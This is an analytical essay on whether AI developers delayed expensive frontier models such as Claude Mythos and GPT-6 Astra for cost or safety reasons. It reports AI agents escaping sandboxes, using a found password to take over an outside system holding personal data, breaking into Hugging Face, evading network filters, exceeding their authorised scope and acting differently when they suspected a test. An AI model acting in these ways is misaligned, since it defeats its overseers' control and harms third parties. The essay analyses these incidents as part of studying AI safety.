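By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very expensive model, on 27 February 2025. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model. Any developer with a paid account could use GPT-4.5 through the API, the interface through which software calls a model. Altman said that OpenAI had run out of chips, so ChatGPT subscribers on the $200-a-month plan got it before those on cheaper plans.

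In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July. It recommended GPT-4.1, which did as well or better on many tasks and cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. So OpenAI responded to GPT-4.5's high cost first by charging a high price and making users wait for access, and then by offering a cheaper replacement.

Developers based their safety work on whether they considered a model frontier, not on how many people would use it. OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-4.5 but none for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. That is reasonable if the cheaper model can do nothing new. But by the same reasoning, a developer that replaces an expensive system with a cheap one of similar ability may see little need to study the cheap one.

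### The leaked draft about Claude Mythos

A year later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported for Fortune on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos, in a public data store. The draft described Mythos as larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, which had been Anthropic's top tier. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that Mythos was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The company said it would start with a small group of users for cybersecurity reasons, because it believed the model was far ahead of any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

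Fortune paraphrased the point about cost. The stronger wording comes from copies of the draft that allegedly surfaced online afterwards. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promising to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The Decoder reported that the copies matched what Fortune had shared, but Anthropic described the material only as early drafts, and its reasons could change before launch.

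In April, Anthropic gave the model, now called Claude Mythos Preview, to a group it named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The group was to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times that of Opus 4.6 according to the model-comparison site LLM Stats. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the list price. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

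Even at that price, Mythos Preview probably cost less than a person for much of the software work it could do. Claude Opus 5, a later model, writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. At that speed, an hour of output from Mythos Preview would have cost about $24. Input charges can multiply that several times, but the engineer in METR's comparison cost $120 an hour. Anthropic could therefore have sold the model widely to customers who would have saved money by using it, so it gave up more revenue by waiting than it would have with a system that cost more than human labor.

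### Held back for danger or for cost

GPT-4.5 is the best reason to doubt that cost alone explains why Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 to anyone, even though it was three times as expensive as Mythos Preview for input and slightly more expensive for output. Anthropic chose Mythos Preview's users by what they would do with the model, and it gave many of them credits instead of seeking the customers who would pay the most.

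On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of them and went only to vetted users. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Because the model and price were the same, cost cannot explain why one version stayed restricted. Anthropic has kept this division since, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest restricted version at the same price as the public one.

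Anthropic gave investors the same reason in its S-1, attributing the limits on Mythos Preview to the model's capabilities, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. A company can be sued over a misleading prospectus. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision was voluntary. That counts in the company's favour, but it also means the company could have chosen differently.

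The argument for cost reduction rests on timing. In the draft, Anthropic promised greater efficiency before any general release, and when the general release came, the price was 60 per cent lower. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so buyers got at least the same ability for much less money. Chips were still scarce at launch. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they had to buy credits until Anthropic had more capacity.

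Both readings can be true, because Anthropic probably needed both a cheaper model and adequate safeguards before it would release. The draft suggests that it would have waited for a cheaper model even if the safeguards had been ready in April, and its treatment of Mythos 5 suggests that it would have waited for safeguards even if the model had been cheap by then. The release date then depended on which work finished last, and Anthropic has not said which that was. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to" confidence in the safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. She spoke about a week after Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale, when the company had strong reasons to ship a major product and to present the launch as careful.

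Anthropic's work in the spring of 2026 is mildly encouraging about the choice between cost reduction and safety research. The company did both at once, and no outside evidence suggests that either left the other short of resources. But the safety work visible to outsiders was the kind Anthropic needed for the launch.

### What Anthropic did to release Fable 5

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and copying Claude's abilities into a rival's model. When one flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short early test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days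 to look for attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It therefore sent most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the older model, and planned to narrow the block later. A developer under time pressure can avoid both a long delay and an unsafe release by temporarily selling a product that is less useful to some customers, such as biologists. This works for misuse because a classifier can recognise a topic, but it would not work for a model that might act against its owner on any topic.

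At some point between Fable 5's launch and the end of August, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a reason that had little to do with cost reduction or safety research. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the suspension to government directives. In its own notices, Anthropic mentions export controls on Mythos 5 and says that it restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A government can thus delay an expensive model that its developer considers ready, a possibility that none of the race models includes.

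### Price and behaviour after the release

Anthropic has since released two more versions. The table's last column gives the share of tasks in which the restricted version used passwords or files from outside its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. The test had more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could only be solved by escaping, and the sandbox was deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported the results.

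| Version | Released in 2026 | Price for input / output | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 / $125 | No figure |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | $10 / $50 | 39% |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | $10 / $50 | 21% |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | $8 / $40 | 3.1% |

The price fell about threefold in seven months, or roughly sevenfold a year, while the models also improved. Researchers have found a 5- to 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance. The price fell in steps, like most prices that have fallen in this market. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the latest versions generate text up to 30 per cent faster.

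With Fable 5.1, Anthropic made a 75 per cent cut in its charge for text that the model has already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's rate card lists the new charge as $0.25 per million tokens, so the old one was $1. The headline price did not change, but the saving can be large for an agent on a long task, which rereads the same material many times. A job in which the agent reads a million new tokens, rereads 20 million and writes 100,000 would have cost $35 before the cut and $20 after it. The same job would cost $16 on Fable 5.2, which charges $0.20 per million tokens for rereading.

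Cheaper tiers caught up even faster. In June, Anthropic charged half as much for Opus 4.8 as for Fable 5. By July it had Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Opus 5.5 followed in September, within weeks of Fable 5.1, and outscored Fable 5.1 on nearly every test in the comparison Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. The most expensive model was therefore clearly the best for only weeks at a time, which is about how long researchers have to learn from such a model before a cheap equivalent appears.

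On the sandbox test, the cheaper models behaved better than the expensive ones they overtook. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This is evidence that cutting costs need not make a model less safe. Anthropic's classifiers also became more precise. They blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic reports no loss of protection.

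Two facts make the trend less reassuring. The 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Anthropic also released Mythos 5 to customers in June, when its own assessment found little misaligned behaviour, about as much as in Opus 4.8. It held the model back until it had safeguards against dangerous users, but the model's readiness to leave a sandbox did not delay the launch, perhaps because nobody had yet measured it as this test later did.

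Customers have good reason to want an agent that stays in the environment they put it in, so this work was also product development. Anthropic's spending during the same months on research questions with no effect on sales is unknown.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Astra having reached Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work that used Astra but did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began offering the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full capabilities.

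This is much the same solution as with Fable and Mythos, and it shows that the risk of misuse may cause little delay once a company has classifiers it trusts. OpenAI made its first sales less than four weeks after its first warning. No public account suggests that OpenAI was waiting to make Astra cheaper.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could not solve this problem by choosing users or using a classifier for dangerous topics, because a model that exceeds its instructions could do so on a harmless job for an honest customer.

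Of all the releases here, this is the clearest case of a safety finding that stopped a valuable product. OpenAI gave up its best model just after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The sacrifice was limited because OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost about a fifth as much as Astra, so most customers still had something new to buy. By November it was also selling GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer whose only human-level system failed such a test would have no cheaper version to sell in the meantime, and might be under much more pressure to explain the result away.

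### What triggered the pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed training in 2026. OpenAI's decisions became public through its own statements and press reports, and Anthropic's through blog posts, its S-1 and an essay by Amodei.

| Developer and time | What it stopped | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July |
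| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Its models had entered outside systems during tests |
| OpenAI, late September | Training and tool use by its most capable models, with some exceptions | Agents had got around limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, autumn | The start of pre-training for its next frontier model | No specific incident |

In three of the four cases, the company acted after its models had done something that outsiders knew about or would probably discover. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes one of Anthropic's incidents, in which an error during tests with a partner left the test environment connected to the internet. One model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system, where it reached an individual's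 personal data. Four models had access to real systems this way, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. After such an incident, a company has to answer to lawyers, customers and regulators as well as its own safety staff.

Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ on the trigger. The Press Trust of India tied it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press tied it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both are again visible failures. They support the view that a developer can put safety first once something has gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do with an expensive system that had behaved well so far.

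Anthropic's delay in the autumn is more informative because no incident forced it. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei said the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and better protect its model weights against theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to a model's release, whereas Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, says the delay applies to pre-training and does not affect current products. The two are easy to confuse because Amodei also said Anthropic had postponed some launches until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested that model further.

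The pre-training delay may well be the one Anthropic had already disclosed in the S-1, so it would be wrong to count the two as separate evidence.

Anthropic was in a better position to wait than most developers. In late October, thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Opus 5.5 clearly gave the company the best product on the market, at least for the moment. By then the company also had more cash than it could spend in a year. Amodei indicated that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, and that he hoped the delay would lead others to support a broader halt. He would like the government to have the power to require pauses in training. This is consistent with the race models, which suggest that a developer with a modest lead would slow a little and ask for a common rule before slowing further.

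### People moved from cost to safety

Amodei also disclosed a staff transfer, which companies almost never do. According to Rojas, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to alignment and security. Inference staff make models cheaper to serve, so at least some engineers went directly from cost reduction to safety. The transfer involved roughly 2 per cent of Anthropic's workforce of about 5,300, but a larger share of the specialists who can do this work. Anthropic did not say how many came from inference or how long they would stay.

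Otherwise, the pauses stopped the training of more capable models, the use of powerful agents, or a release, and none targeted work on cost reduction. While pre-training is paused, a developer can keep distilling its existing models, improving its serving software and selling the results, and it can use the idle training chips to do so. Anthropic's 9 November price cut came in the month it had originally planned to begin pre-training. The pauses are good evidence that safety can sometimes take priority over capability research, but much weaker evidence that it would take priority over making an existing system cheap enough to sell.

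One measure in Amodei's essay could delay cost reduction. Johnson reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. If the rule covers distillation, it would guarantee safety researchers two weeks with a new system before anyone starts copying it into a cheaper one. OpenAI's August pause lasted about as long, and two weeks is about 2 per cent of the 24-month expensive period in the earlier example.
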